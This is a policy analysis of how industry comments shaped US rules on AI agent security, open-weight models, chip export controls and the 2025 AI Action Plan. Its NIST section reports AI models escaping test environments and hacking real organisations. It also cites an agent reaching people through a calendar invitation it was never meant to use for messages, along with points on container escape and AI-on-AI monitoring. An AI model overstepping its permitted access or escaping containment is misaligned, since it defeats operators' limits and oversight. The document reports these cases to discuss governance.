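In announcing its request for comments, NIST (2026) said the replies would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices". NIST also has no general power to impose rules on AI companies. Commenters who asked for voluntary guidance were therefore asking for what NIST already planned to produce. Their comments are more informative when they discuss what other parts of government should do.

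The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which leading AI developers fund, welcomed voluntary guidelines in a three-page letter. It asked CAISI for research on prompt injection, methods for evaluating agents, and guidance on giving them access to tools. These would be useful but would not oblige the Forum's members to do anything. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* went beyond NIST's remit and argued that governments should pass new laws only to fill "identified, demonstrable policy gaps". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote mainly about antitrust law.

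| Commenter | Main requests | Position on binding requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shared definitions, tests of agent security, open standards led by industry | Opposed mandated designs, but allowed for measurement requirements in regulation "where appropriate" |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research, evaluation methods, guidance on tool access | Asked for none |
| CCIA | Open-source testing tools, outcomes instead of prescribed designs, government purchasing of secure products | No new law without a proven gap |
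| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Antitrust protection for security collaboration, regulatory sandboxes | Wanted relief from existing law |
| CNAS | Research on agents that could operate without a human owner, identity checks for agents, retention of activity records | Voluntary guidelines |
| FDD | Updated NIST standards, a national testing capability, an ingredients list for AI products | Compliance as a condition of federal contracts |

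The think tanks did not oppose industry as a bloc. FDD took the toughest position. It wanted federal buyers to require compliance with the updated standards and an "AI bill of materials" showing where a product's data and models came from. It also wanted the centres where industries share cyber threat information to add mandatory categories for reporting agent incidents.

CNAS was closer to the companies on the form of guidance but made a request that many of them would dislike. It suggested that guidelines set a minimum period, for example 30 days, for keeping records of how agents behave, to help investigators work out what went wrong. Hayum and colleagues acknowledged that some AI providers promise business customers that they will store nothing, so they proposed limiting the records to metadata and behavioural signals and restricting access to them.

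In *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute asks antitrust agencies to reassure rival developers that they can work together on safety and security, and asks regulators to let companies test products under supervision. Wallsten and Oh Lam, in the Technology Policy Institute's review, list CEI among the groups urging voluntary guidance, but CEI never asks for that in its comment. Its requests are consistent with a preference for light regulation, but the review's summary leaves them out.

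### Recommending what one already sells

Many companies proposed standards that resembled their own products. The domain name company GoDaddy recommended a naming system for agents based on internet domains. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, wanted organisations to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, proposed an "Agentic SOC", a security operations centre that would watch agents, isolate suspicious ones and reverse their actions. The OpenID Foundation, which submitted *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), also had a stake in the outcome, as a non-profit that has maintained identity standards for nearly two decades.

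Anthropic's example was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The company released MCP in late 2024 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In its comment, Anthropic cited MCP as proof that industry-led bodies can produce credible standards faster than traditional ones, and urged CAISI to take advisory roles in industry-led bodies. Promoting MCP is less self-serving than promoting a proprietary product because Anthropic gave up ownership, but the company still benefits if the government favours a protocol that Anthropic designed and has already built into its products.

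CCIA did the same for its members. Its comment recommends protocols for communication between agents and strict limits on their tools, and its footnotes cite Google's protocol, Amazon's security framework and Meta's rule for designing agents.

A recommendation can be both self-interested and correct. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that developers should confine agents in virtual machines instead of containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. That is true, and a single flaw in that core can let an agent out. NIST can check an argument like this on its merits. It would have more trouble assessing whether agents need a new naming system at all, because the companies that know most about the subject would sell the system.

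Companies also had a commercial dispute over agent identity. Anthropic agreed that agents should identify themselves to websites, but warned that "infrastructure intermediaries" could then block agents by default or charge them. It also said foreign developers might not disclose their agents, so a standard that penalised disclosure would put American developers at a disadvantage. Cloudflare, which also filed in the docket, helps website owners block AI crawlers or charge them, while Anthropic sells an agent that browses the web. Both companies wanted verifiable identity, but which of them benefits could depend on the standard chosen.

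Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process, because the commenters work at many different levels of the industry. They worry more that once NIST chooses a design, every other firm must build around it, which gives the firm behind it a lasting advantage. They credit ACT, a trade association for app developers, as the only commenter to raise competition directly. That slightly understates Anthropic's attention to the issue, since it devoted several passages to gatekeepers and lock-in. But only ACT seems to have argued that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

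### Did CAISI follow the filings?

In May 2026 CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing cybersecurity practice needs adapting. Commenters saw a role for government in offering guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards.

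The first substantial guidance came in October, after CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. As most commenters had asked, the guidance is voluntary and builds on existing NIST frameworks, citing specific controls throughout.

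Anthropic asked NIST to develop vocabulary for cases in which an AI agent gets around a limit by using access it was given. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events "without lawful authority" that endanger information or computer systems. In Anthropic's example, an agent that has no access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The user had given it access to the calendar, so nobody broke in and nothing malfunctioned.

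The October guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. According to a footnote, the incident need not involve cybersecurity and could be an unauthorised payment or contact with an outsider. The calendar message would probably qualify if the operator had meant to stop the agent from contacting people. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent told to delete last month's emails and those from one person might delete everything in either group, when the user meant only emails in both. That may not count as "uninstructed", because the user did tell the agent to delete emails.

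This is a fairly good case of a commenter's influence under the four conditions used earlier. The request was specific, and something close to it appears in the later text. But NIST's original notice had already listed untampered models as a source of risk, and Microsoft made a similar argument about the definition. The footnote compares the new term with NIST's existing definition and the statute behind it, without crediting any comment.

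Recent events are another explanation. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. After that, the agencies would have needed a term for the problem even if nobody had commented.

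The guidance also calls on companies to work with independent auditors, notify the government and share information publicly, none of which the main industry comments requested. Anthropic had encouraged companies to share incident data, but neither it nor the Frontier Model Forum nor CCIA proposed notifying the government. FDD's call for incident reporting came closer to the guidance, as did the Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which proposed a technical system for overseeing agents and reporting incidents. The agencies also warned against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Johnson notes that the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just told Congress that this was standard practice among leading developers.

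NIST's other publications since the docket closed offer less evidence of influence. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addresses a subject that many commenters had pressed, but NIST was already preparing a concept paper on agent identity when they submitted their comments. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which it said drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Because the draft focuses on attacks, it doesn't obviously fill the gap Anthropic had complained about, which concerned agents that nobody has attacked.

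### The 2024 docket on open-weight models

The agent docket was about how to make a technology safer, but NTIA had earlier asked whether the government should restrict powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had directed the Commerce Department to examine these models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them or cut off a dangerous user, and others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publication also lets universities and small firms study and adapt models they couldn't afford to train, and lets a hospital run one without sending patient data to another company.

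NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. The companies' positions broadly matched how they made money. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models and did not depend on selling access to them, defended openness and argued that outside scrutiny makes models safer. IBM, which sells services built on open models, also opposed restrictions. A few months earlier, the two companies had founded the AI Alliance, a coalition promoting open AI.

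OpenAI, which earned its revenue from closed models, took a middle position. It told NTIA that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed releases. But it pointed out that controlling access had let it shut out hackers linked to foreign states, which it couldn't have done after publishing the weights. In a policy essay from the same month, *Third-Party Testing as a Key Ingredient of AI Policy*, Anthropic accepted that most existing systems were safe to release openly, but doubted that full openness would remain compatible with safety for the most advanced models.

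Civil society groups were divided. Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups and academics signed a letter to the Commerce Secretary defending openness, while some AI safety groups wanted the government to be able to stop the release of the most dangerous models. Having digital rights groups on its side made Meta's position look less purely commercial.

NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, assess it against agreed warning signs, and act if the danger became serious enough. Meta and IBM got the result they wanted for existing models, and the recommended monitoring would cover the future models that worried some commenters.

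NTIA probably would have advised against restrictions even without the comments from Meta and its allies. The order required it to consider benefits as well as risks. In its request for comment, NTIA had already asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, and its report relied largely on that comparison. It weighed the "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that publishing weights adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which appeared around the time the docket opened. American export law also generally does not restrict published software, so restricting weights would have reversed a long-standing policy on thin evidence.

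The comments more plausibly influenced the report's supporting material. NTIA had to describe the benefits of open models for research, competition and privacy, and could draw examples from hundreds of people who used them. Comments may also have discouraged NTIA from recommending an intermediate measure, such as licensing for the largest models. Nobody can test that from the docket, because NTIA published no draft.

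The Biden administration kept the same policy in January 2025, when BIS's diffusion rule exempted published weights from its controls. That month, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, and companies again argued for open weights in the 2025 White House docket. OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

### Voluntary, risk-based and internationally aligned

Trade associations make much the same request in nearly every docket on standards. They want guidance that is voluntary, more demanding for risky uses than for trivial ones, and consistent with standards elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, quotes the technology association TechNet calling for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks" and a collaborative, iterative approach.

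Each part of the request has a practical benefit for companies. Voluntary guidance carries no fines and leaves a company free to ignore advice that doesn't suit its product. A risk-based approach lets a company argue that most of its products are low-risk. Alignment lets it use one compliance programme in every market. A company that helps write the standard can start from practices it already follows.

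International alignment has less support than the other two. Some companies would rather foreign rules matched American practice than the reverse. Anthropic argued that open industry bodies would help keep major agent standards "under American stewardship", whereas influence is harder to coordinate in international processes. CNAS, by contrast, imagined its identity system becoming an international standard like the one that secures web traffic.

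There are also good reasons for the request. Developers disagree about how to build agents, and a rule that required one design could prevent a safer one. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that the attacks it described came from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents. By October the agencies were responding to real incidents from that summer, most of which involved models escaping from tests. They could publish guidance within weeks, much faster than they could normally have issued a binding rule.

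But the same events also count against relying on voluntary practice. In March, companies recommended that developers confine agents and limit their access. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts said the environments that AI companies used for testing that summer lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. The recommendations mostly concerned products that customers were using, and a company can sincerely believe in a control but apply it badly. Still, agreement on best practice evidently didn't ensure that the companies followed it.

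Critics also argue that voluntary standards can displace binding rules as well as fall short of them. If an industry can point to a respected framework, legislators may see less need for a law. CCIA openly uses this reasoning in its comment, saying that existing voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline for agents and warning that overlapping laws could stifle innovation.

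Research on other industries gives the critics some support. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can deter regulation by making voluntary improvements, because citizens then have less to gain from campaigning. They found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which suggests that the threat of regulation prompted the cuts. Their model also implies that the public can be better off, since it gets some of the benefits of regulation without a political fight. However, King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme at that time had no real penalties for members who fell short.

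Voluntary standards can also lead to binding ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it too. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. FDD wants standards for AI agents to follow the same path. Colorado's original 2024 AI law gave NIST's AI framework some legal weight by letting companies that followed it use that as part of a defence.

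A company's request for voluntary guidance from NIST is weak evidence of whether it is trying to avoid regulation. Its response to proposals to make the guidance compulsory is better evidence. CCIA's comment sets a high bar for any new law. Anthropic left room for regulators to require measurement, and in 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The two comments use similar language about avoiding prescriptive rules, so counting words such as "voluntary" and "risk-based" would put them on the same side.

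## What did chip makers, cloud firms and AI labs say about export controls, and what happened to the rules?

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a company that exports an advanced chip without a required licence can face heavy fines and criminal charges. BIS, which issues the licences, has rewritten its rules on AI chips several times since October 2022. When it has asked for comments, it has generally done so after issuing the rule, so the best way to judge a comment's effect is by what BIS did next.

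### The cloud question in January 2024

The controls first covered physical shipments, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public how to handle cloud customers developing powerful AI models on rented chips.

The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), which has more than 400 members, urged BIS to "proceed with great caution". It argued that new controls would make foreign customers nervous about depending on American cloud companies while European governments were trying to build up their own. It also said the controls would duplicate President Biden's executive order on AI, which already imposed reporting duties on cloud providers. The second argument no longer applied after President Trump revoked the order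 a year later.

Its most practical objection was that cloud companies couldn't tell BIS whether a customer was building a dangerous model, because customers encrypt their data and regard their training methods as trade secrets. This is a good argument against a rule based on the kind of model a customer trains, but a much weaker one against a rule based on the customer's location and how much computing power it rents. A provider has to know how much computing power a customer uses to send a bill, and can usually find out where the customer is based.

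The association also asked that, if BIS went ahead anyway, customers, not providers, supply any required information. It wanted BIS to publish a complete list of the restricted entities and to treat American and foreign providers equally. It asked BIS to count a company as Chinese under the existing chip rules only if a firm headquartered in China owned a majority of it. It also drafted a replacement for one line of the chip classifications, so that resellers could tell from a product's code whether its maker had designed it for data centres.

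### How the diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last week in office. Companies had previously needed licences mainly to send advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The new rule required licences worldwide, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was and how much computing power it wanted.

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which companies called tiers. Tier 1 covered 18 low-risk destinations, where many buyers needed no individual licence, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip makers' trade body. Tier 3 covered China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, where BIS left existing restrictions unchanged. Tier 2 covered all other countries, including India and Poland.

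The rule capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million units of total processing performance. Once sales reached the cap, BIS would normally refuse further licences. The rule also let a single Tier 2 customer buy up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives that allowance as 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million. At the same rate, the national cap was about 50,000 H100s. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with America's could double its cap to 100,000 chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

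The largest cloud companies could apply for a trusted status that made it easier to build data centres in many countries, if they met strict security standards and limited how much of their capacity they put abroad. BIS also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, the first American control of that kind.

### The case against the rule

The Semiconductor Industry Association called for a "significant rethink" in its comment of 15 April 2025. It filed a month before the deadline to give the new administration time to act before companies had to comply. Its members account for more than 99% of American semiconductor revenue, and the caps would limit what they could sell.

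Most of the comment is about how the caps would work in practice. India and Luxembourg would have the same allowance. A single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap, so every company would have a reason to apply early and ask for more than it needed. Many NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia, were in Tier 2, and the association wanted BIS to go back to the country groups it already used for other export controls.

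In its best technical point, the association calculated that BIS would count the same chip against national caps repeatedly, because chips often cross several borders during manufacture and a separate BIS rule treated many unfinished chips as data centre products. A country with large packaging plants could therefore exceed its cap without gaining any data centres, so even officials who supported the caps would have had reason to fix the problem.

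The association also warned that thresholds in fixed units would quickly become outdated, because the processing performance of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. Anthropic considered this a benefit, because it expected controlled countries to stay at the rule's technology threshold while America and its partners moved on to better chips.

Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, made its case before there was a docket. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post on the company's blog, executive vice president Glueck (2025) predicted that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. He claimed it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to Chinese ones. He wanted BIS to control specific dangers, such as weapons design and the most advanced models,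 and to concentrate on the few sites large enough to train such models. He said those sites were easy to spot because they use so much electricity.

Oracle's Glueck objected to the cost of the trusted status for cloud companies, though Oracle might have been expected to like it. The rule would hold ordinary commercial data centres to FedRAMP High, a security standard designed for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and he said most of them had no reason to meet it. The chip makers objected that the status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers, which would also have left them with fewer customers.

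Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sells neither chips nor models, focused on the spread of American models. Its comment argues that global use gives developers data for research and revenue to repay the $1 trillion that investors had pledged to AI. On that view, any barrier to exporting models weakens the companies it is meant to protect. The argument is more convincing against limits on who may use a model than against a licence requirement for exporting its weights, because a developer can serve many foreign customers from computers in America and still collect the data and revenue.

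### Why Anthropic wanted the rule kept

Anthropic filed on 29 April and "strongly" supported the rule. It urged the administration to leave it in force while making any changes, and not to delay the compliance date, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips and would use any extra time to buy more. It also wanted several parts tightened:

- BIS should reduce the 1,700-chip allowance, since smugglers could split a large order into small ones.
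- Tier 2 countries with good security should be able to earn larger allowances, but countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to act against smuggling and against remote access from China.
- BIS should control the weights of certain models and get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic buys computing power and sells access to closed models, so a cap on foreign chip sales cost it little, hampered its Chinese competitors and could leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic said in its filing that a chip shortage was holding back American labs, and that there wouldn't be enough chips to build large data centres at home and abroad at the same time. Its position on weights is harder to explain by self-interest, because a licence for exporting closed weights would have applied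 to developers like Anthropic but not to rivals that publish theirs.

In its filing, Anthropic cited an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021, compared with threefold for Chinese labs. Anthropic said controls had "seemingly" slowed the Chinese labs. But the slowdown began about a year before the first big chip controls of October 2022, so something else must have started it.

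The smuggling examples have a similar problem. One is a woman who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but the article in Anthropic's footnote is about ordinary Intel processors for personal computers. In another, a company sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea, but they were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each, whereas an H100 costs more than $20,000 by the filing's own figures. The most relevant case was in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. It supports the argument that controlling shipments to China alone leaves third countries open as a route.

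### Would foreign buyers turn to Chinese chips?

The two sides mainly disagreed about what customers in capped countries would do when they couldn't buy more American chips. If they could buy something nearly as good from Huawei, American firms would lose sales under the cap and nobody would be safer. Otherwise, the cap would keep advanced computing in America and allied countries.

The chip makers expected caps to make customers switch to Chinese suppliers. As evidence, they cited two news reports that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud businesses abroad, one from May 2024 and the other from days after the rule was published. Both companies were expanding anyway, so the reports don't show that caps would drive customers to them.

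Anthropic had more evidence. It calculated that Huawei's newest chip did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's, and cited a finding that only about 20% of the units of one leading Huawei chip were made without defects. These figures suggest that Chinese suppliers couldn't have replaced American chips in large numbers in 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2030, and the chip makers feared that in the longer term, customers who had built their systems around Chinese hardware and software might not come back.

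The association asked the government for "a verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign chips were available in sufficient quantities. The request was reasonable, and the findings could have gone against the association's own members.

### The end of the diffusion rule

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The comment period ended two days later, on the day companies would have had to start complying.

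| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Software & Information Industry Association opposes cloud controls |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule takes effect; BIS publishes it on the 15th |
| 15 April 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association asks for a rethink |
| 29 April 2025 | Anthropic asks BIS to keep the rule and strengthen it |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces it will not enforce the rule |
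| 15 May 2025 | Comment period ends; BIS has posted 67 comments by the 17th |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS eases its policy on selling Nvidia H200 chips to China, without asking for comments |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the diffusion rule and restricts remote access to chips |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the remote-access rule close |

The decision matched what the chip makers had asked for, and they had filed early enough for officials to read their comment first. But their request to drop the rule was general and many others wanted the same thing, so the match is weak evidence of influence. Trump had ordered agencies in January 2025 to remove barriers to American AI leadership, and the association's comment quoted the White House on the subject. Morrison Foerster notes that foreign partners and allies, as well as industry, protested the rule. Trump was in Saudi Arabia, one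 of the countries subject to the rule's caps, on the day of the announcement. The new administration would probably have dropped a Biden rule that allies disliked even if no one had filed comments.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after the announcement. Some parts of it had restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster reports that companies weren't sure which of those parts still applied. So even the firms that had won had a reason to want the text removed.

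BIS finally removed the rule in November 2026, including the caps and the licence requirement for model weights, but kept the exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained only that this exception was too narrow, since it covered production and storage but not repair.

### Selling the H200 to China

The decision worth most to Nvidia had no comment docket. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS formalised the change the following month.

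The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below certain performance limits, and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for chips. Its shipments to China can't exceed half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the seller must list any remote users based in China or seven other places.

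BIS issued this as a final rule, citing the law that exempts export controls from notice and comment, and didn't invite comments afterwards. The conditions on American supply address a concern in Anthropic's filing about scarce chips going abroad, but BIS doesn't credit anyone with the idea in the text. Otherwise, the outcome was the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had applauded the government in its filing for restricting the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

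### Remote access in November 2026

The 2026 remote-access rule imposed the kind of control that the Software & Information Industry Association had warned against almost three years earlier. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply firms based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries with computing power above the 12-million-unit threshold (about 760 H100s at the rate used above). The rule also applies if the centre will supply a Chinese-owned subsidiary elsewhere.

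A data centre operator that buys chips for permitted customers and later starts renting a large amount of capacity to Chinese ones needs a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, because BIS counts linked sites together.

BIS also required licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The remote-access control does not cover Chinese firms that use the chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

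The timing suggests that a scandal did more than any comment to bring about the rule. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reported that the rule followed increased scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Two weeks later, the scandal was still prompting debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep its chips from China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026).

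But officials had been moving towards a control for some time. They asked about cloud access in 2023. When they dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, they promised guidance warning companies about letting American chips train Chinese models, and in January 2026 they added a condition about remote users to H200 licences. Congress wanted action as well. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the closing of loopholes he said China had exploited "for years". The scandal probably explains why the rule came out in November more than why the government wanted one.

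### What the comments predicted

| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls on cloud access | Software & Information Industry Association | BIS imposed one in 2026 |
| Put the burden of reporting on cloud customers, not providers | Software & Information Industry Association | Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers |
| Publish a full list of restricted customers | Software & Information Industry Association | The control covers every firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
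| Treat American and foreign providers alike | Software & Information Industry Association | The remote-access control covers data centres anywhere; American firms are exempt from the separate five-country licence |
| Rethink the tiers and caps | Semiconductor Industry Association | BIS dropped both |
| Use the existing country groups | Semiconductor Industry Association | BIS returned to them, then added five countries |
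| Keep the diffusion rule and don't pause it | Anthropic | BIS never enforced it |
| Control the weights of certain models | Anthropic; Cato opposed limits on spreading models | BIS removed the control |
| Act against remote access from China | Anthropic | BIS did so directly, not through agreements with other governments |

Neither side's comments reliably predicted the outcome. The government's decisions matched the chip makers' position in May 2025 and January 2026, but not in November 2026. Anthropic lost on the rule it defended, but the government adopted one of its aims 18 months later, by a different method and after a scandal. The chip makers' success with the country groups is also ambiguous, since removing the diffusion rule's tiers would have restored the older groups automatically.

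Commenters were better at predicting which details would matter. In 2024 the Software & Information Industry Association warned that tracing a company's ultimate owner is "exceedingly complex" and asked for a simple majority test. The 2026 rule expects data centres to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China or the other listed places, which is the burden the association feared. BIS did avoid the association's best objection by basing the threshold on how much computing power a customer gets, so a provider doesn't have to inspect encrypted work to know whether the threshold has been crossed. Only the exception for recommender systems may still require a provider to know what the chips are doing.

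That design could be a response to the 2024 comment or the obvious way to write such a rule. According to BIS, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and they may never have seen the comment.

### What was decided outside the docket

None of the four main decisions since January 2025 came out of a completed comment period, though the law allows this. BIS abandoned the diffusion rule before its docket closed and opened no docket for the H200 rule. It issued the remote-access control and the formal rescission of the diffusion rule in a single document, and took comments only afterwards.

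There is some evidence that companies reached officials earlier. Glueck was discussing passages from a draft of the diffusion rule ten days before it was published, so Oracle knew a good deal about the text before the public could read it. He complained that companies would have only 60 days after publication to comply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave them 120. Because this specific change appeared within days of a public complaint, it is a better candidate for industry influence than anything in the later docket. Nothing shows that Oracle's post caused it, and other companies had probably complained too.

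A more serious allegation concerns how the rules were enforced. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that relies on unnamed officials. Commerce investigators were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to the report, Nvidia's general counsel contacted them in August 2025 and cited permission from the under secretary who runs BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that Nvidia could reach the investigators, not that it changed what they did.

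Besides lobbying, a change of president, objections from allied governments, pressure from Congress and a scandal affected these rules from outside the docket, and chip makers had no control over most of these influences. Direct access probably mattered most in the H200 decision, which the president announced himself and which benefited a few identifiable companies. It does not explain the November 2026 rule well, because Nvidia and the cloud companies had strong reasons to oppose that rule.

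Companies can still ask BIS to change the threshold or the ownership checks until the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers must have a licence by about 17 February, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change the terms in response to comments. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over what it calls "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal.

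## Which industry requests reached the 2025 White House AI Action Plan?

The White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan before publishing any text. This gave companies a better chance of shaping the result than they had with most of BIS's chip rules, which the agency wrote before taking comments. President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and gave his staff 180 days to write it. OSTP asked the public on 6 February what the plan should contain, took replies until 15 March, and released the plan on 23 July.

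Before companies commented, a presidential order had made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and OSTP had asked for actions that would serve that aim without burdening private companies. A company that asked for faster data-centre permits was therefore asking for something the president had already promised. Requests that went beyond his stated aims are better evidence of whether the comments influenced the plan.

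Two of the four conditions used earlier to judge Colorado's rules can't be applied to the Action Plan. OSTP published no draft, so nobody can check whether a request was missing from it. Officials also had no reason to credit anyone, because OSTP had asked commenters to state that the government could reuse their submissions "without attribution", as OpenAI (2025) does on its first page.

The plan is advisory and, unlike a rule, has no legal force, according to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders that do bind federal agencies, covering data-centre permits, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government.

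### Who wrote to the White House

In March 2025 the law firm Mintz (2025) reported an official count of 8,755 comments. OSTP published 10,068 comments in late April. Individuals wrote 9,313 of these, or about 93%, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. About 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many of them were worried about artists. More than 90% of their comments were very short, hostile and contained no policy proposal, and about 40% were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym.

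The other 755 comments came from companies, associations, universities, non-profits and local governments. That April, officials promised in a Federal Register (2025) notice to consider the comments again when updating the government's AI research strategy.

### Sorting the docket into six worldviews

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to describe the whole docket. They read 45 filings closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from investors, six from industry associations, three from companies in other industries, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to class the author of each of the 10,068 comments as "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and to assign each comment up to two of six worldviews.

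| Worldview | Main concern | Examples from the close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, competitiveness, less regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, documentation, accountability | Microsoft, IBM, Google |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | IBM, Meta, Cloudflare |
| Safety advocate | Severe risks from advanced models | Anthropic, Intel |
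| Public interest AI | Rights, equity, redress for harm | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |

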